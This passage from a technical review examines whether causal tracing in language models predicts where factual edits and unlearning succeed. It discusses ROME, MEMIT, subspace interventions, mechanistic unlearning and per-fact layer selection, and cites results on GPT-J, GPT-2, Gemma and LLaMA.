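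The 94.7% is less informative than it seems because most of it reflects the design of the transformer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The regression on edit layer had a typical error of 0.073, so the standard deviation of all the scores was about $0.073/\sqrt{1-0.947} \approx 0.32$. Since the other layers differed so little, a spread that large means the last layer must have scored close to zero. An edit there could hardly have worked, because ROME changes the output at the subject and no attention module comes after the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt.

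The near-perfect scores elsewhere also leave little variation for tracing to predict. If edits at layer 6 succeed 99% of the time, even a perfect map of where facts are stored could not correlate strongly with success there. Hase and colleagues made this problem worse by tuning the editing methods for high rewrite scores.

Hase and colleagues' results on paraphrases are better evidence because they leave more variance for tracing to explain. For ROME, the edit layer accounted for 27.9% of the variance in how well edits carried over to paraphrases, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%. When they averaged the scores for the original prompt, paraphrases and similar subjects, edits to facts with stronger tracing effects scored slightly lower at most layers.

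The result was also much the same with ten-layer windows, with effects measured only at the last subject token, and with a knockout in place of causal tracing. It held for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where the location should matter most. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison on zsRE questions and on GPT-2 XL, and again found that tracing barely predicted editing success.

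### Erasing, amplifying and forcing facts

Inserting a false answer is an odd way to test where a true one is stored, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Their example fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer, ROME | Most that tracing added, any method |
|---|---|---|---|
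| Original task | answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

Erasure is the most informative of these tasks, because knowing where a fact is stored should help to remove it. Tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of whether erasure would succeed. Fact forcing is a partial exception. It is also the task most similar to causal tracing, since both try to recover the right answer from a damaged prompt. Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing and edit success to the noise added to the prompt, because changing the target answer or lowering a probability instead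 of raising it made no comparable difference. Even in fact forcing, the layer edited predicted success far better than tracing did.

These figures pool facts from different relations. CounterFact has about 34 relations, so the 652 facts average about 19 per relation, and a correlation calculated from 19 facts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.45. Tracing could predict edit success fairly well for capitals and badly for native languages, and this sample would be too small to show the difference. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts about a particular set of relations, that other forms of knowledge may behave differently, and that the results may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

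### Why an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in others. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 10 to the score of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although everything that supported "Seattle" is still in its weights. (The numbers are invented.)

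This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a fact stored in layer 10 should be as easy to rewrite in layer 18, and a weak correlation within the middle layers doesn't count against the map. But edits to GPT-J also scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25, well outside the range Meng and colleagues had in mind. Hase and colleagues find their own suggestion puzzling because a transformer's layers are not freely interchangeable. They cite the same experiments on BERT that Meng and colleagues cited for the opposite point. The two readings are compatible if swapping neighbouring layers does little harm and larger rearrangements do a lot.

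Hase and colleagues also argue that tracing finds states that carry information about the answer, while editing finds weights that can be modified to change the answer. Even an accurate trace can therefore be a poor guide to where an edit will work.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit could succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. An MLP module has many more neurons than outputs, so $W$ discards activity along most directions. In the smallest GPT-2, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Activity along some of the discarded directions may still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Other directions, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could change the answer, but activity along them normally stays constant. An intervention that links a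 discarded direction to a dormant one creates a path from the subject to the answer that the model did not use before.

Their toy network shows how this works. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first value, and the second is zero for every input. If we run the network on $x = 1$ but replace the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the corresponding part from a run on $x = 5$, the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The intervention looks as if it found where the network stores $x$, but the third value, which normally carries $x$ to the output, is still 1.

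They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL. Changing a single direction in an MLP module's activity could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Replacing all of the module's activity with that from a Colosseum prompt had a negligible effect, so the model did not normally use that module to distinguish the two buildings. The effect of the single direction also disappeared when they removed the part of it that $W$ discards.

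To connect this with ROME, Makelov and colleagues approximated each edit by an intervention on one direction. In layers 20 to 35, the approximations closely matched the edits, but their rewrite scores fell below 0.001 without the discarded part. This makes it plausible that ROME often builds a new route, which would explain why it works in so many layers. However, Meng and colleagues made their edits at the early site, below these layers, so the results don't show that an edit at layer 18 works the same way. Makelov and colleagues also scored the match mainly on the edited prompt, not on paraphrases or related facts.

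### Edits at randomly chosen sites

If edits can succeed almost anywhere, success at the predicted site means little without a comparison site. Wang and Veitch (2025) made this comparison for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had identified the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by shifting those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch first repeated this simple edit and found that it worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones.

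They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small change to the weights on pairs of true and false answers. With this stronger method, editing either the chosen heads or 16 random heads worked about as well as editing all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of those five had stood out in the original search.

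The chosen heads' apparent advantage probably came from using the same activation statistics to choose the heads and design the edit. This is a serious reason for caution about inferring location from edits, but it doesn't directly test factual recall. Truthfulness is a general tendency that many parts of a network might influence, while the Space Needle's location is a single association. Wang and Veitch also edited attention heads rather than MLP modules, and one edit had to work for many questions. ROME's weaker results at other tokens show that location still makes some difference when an edit has to generalize to paraphrases and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged.

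### Removing a fact instead of covering it

If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer should still be in the model, and a different question or a little retraining might bring it back. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test whether the location of an edit affects how well it removes knowledge. They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only selected parts of each model, and compared two main ways of selecting those parts.

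One method was to pick the components with the largest effects on the output, using causal tracing or a faster approximation. The other was to look for the MLP modules that retrieve the fact before attention extracts it. For athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sport from the model's internal states, and selected the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so they first found the components that act directly on the answer's score, and then the MLP modules that contribute most through those components.

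In one experiment, Guo and colleagues edited models to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. Edits to the lookup modules carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the other edits, with an advantage of more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup modules. After edits guided by output effects, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, as the override explanation predicts.

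These results complicate the conclusion that localization doesn't help editing. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as erased if the answer became unlikely, which an edit can achieve by blocking extraction, whereas Guo and colleagues tested whether the fact stayed erased. Guo and colleagues' results support a lookup stage in the MLP modules, as in Geva and colleagues' three-step account. They don't support using causal tracing to find that stage, because the components with the largest effects on the output tended to belong to extraction.

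The evidence is strongest for one relation, the sport an athlete plays. It has only three possible answers, so a retrained model can get some athletes right by guessing. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup modules also did better on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, but retraining recovered too little after any kind of edit to distinguish the methods. When Guo and colleagues edited models to say that every player of one sport plays golf, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. They averaged their main results over the three models and did not break CounterFact down by relation, so they can't show whether the best modules to edit for removing facts about capitals are also the best for removing facts about native languages.

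### Choosing the layer in newer models

Some recent editing methods still assume that facts differ in location. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) finds the MLP module that responds most strongly to each fact, then edits that module's layer and its two neighbours. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested how much editing gains from choosing a layer separately for each fact. They tried a variant of ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and the 2025 model Gemma3-12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

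| Model | CounterFact, layer chosen per fact | CounterFact, one layer for all | WikiBio, layer chosen per fact | WikiBio, one layer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy here is measured on the edited prompt. On CounterFact, editing the same layer for every fact was almost as accurate as choosing the best layer for each one. The gap was larger on WikiBio, which has much longer texts, although choosing the best of many layers for each fact also selects some that succeeded by chance. The best layers were similar across five datasets but differed between models. Datta and colleagues conclude that the right layer depends on the model and hardly at all on the data.

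Under the override explanation, an edit at a good layer can override whatever other layers contribute, so the same layer would work even for facts stored in different places. Its success across facts therefore doesn't show that they share one site. Several layers also tied for best on some datasets, so the results don't single out one site.

Datta and colleagues found that causal tracing was a better guide to which layer to edit than random selection, so its averages contain some useful information. But a gradient-based method usually did better. For each layer, it measures how closely the weight changes that would affect the old answer line up with those that would affect the new one. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, edits were right 95.9% of the time at the layer found by this method and 94.2% at the layer found by causal tracing. The advantage was larger on WikiBio, especially in Gemma3. They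 did not test a Qwen model, where strong early attention effects might make it harder to choose a layer.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3, a model that takes both pictures and text, and found that causal tracing helped a little. Layers chosen by tracing scored 95.2% on the edited questions, compared with 94.8% for the last three layers and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the scores were 75.0%, 70.9% and 76.3%. Choosing layers for each input did worst on the ordinary generalization test, so it had no consistent advantage.

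Whether tracing and editing agree also depends on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the layers with strong tracing effects in LLaDA were almost exactly those where edits worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. Both models have the early MLP site, so finding it was not enough to predict where edits would succeed. Outside factual recall, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a similar split for edits meant to correct the behaviour of AI agents. Restricting edits to the layers with the strongest causal effects worked in a Qwen model but failed in a Gemma model, and attempts to predict which pattern other models would follow were unsuccessful.

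Datta and colleagues report that Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis found the same weak link between tracing and editing in additional models. Nobody appears to have published this comparison separately for each relation, for common-sense judgements, or for facts that change over time. Datta and colleagues use five datasets but don't fill this gap, because they compare whole datasets and not the traces of individual facts within a relation.
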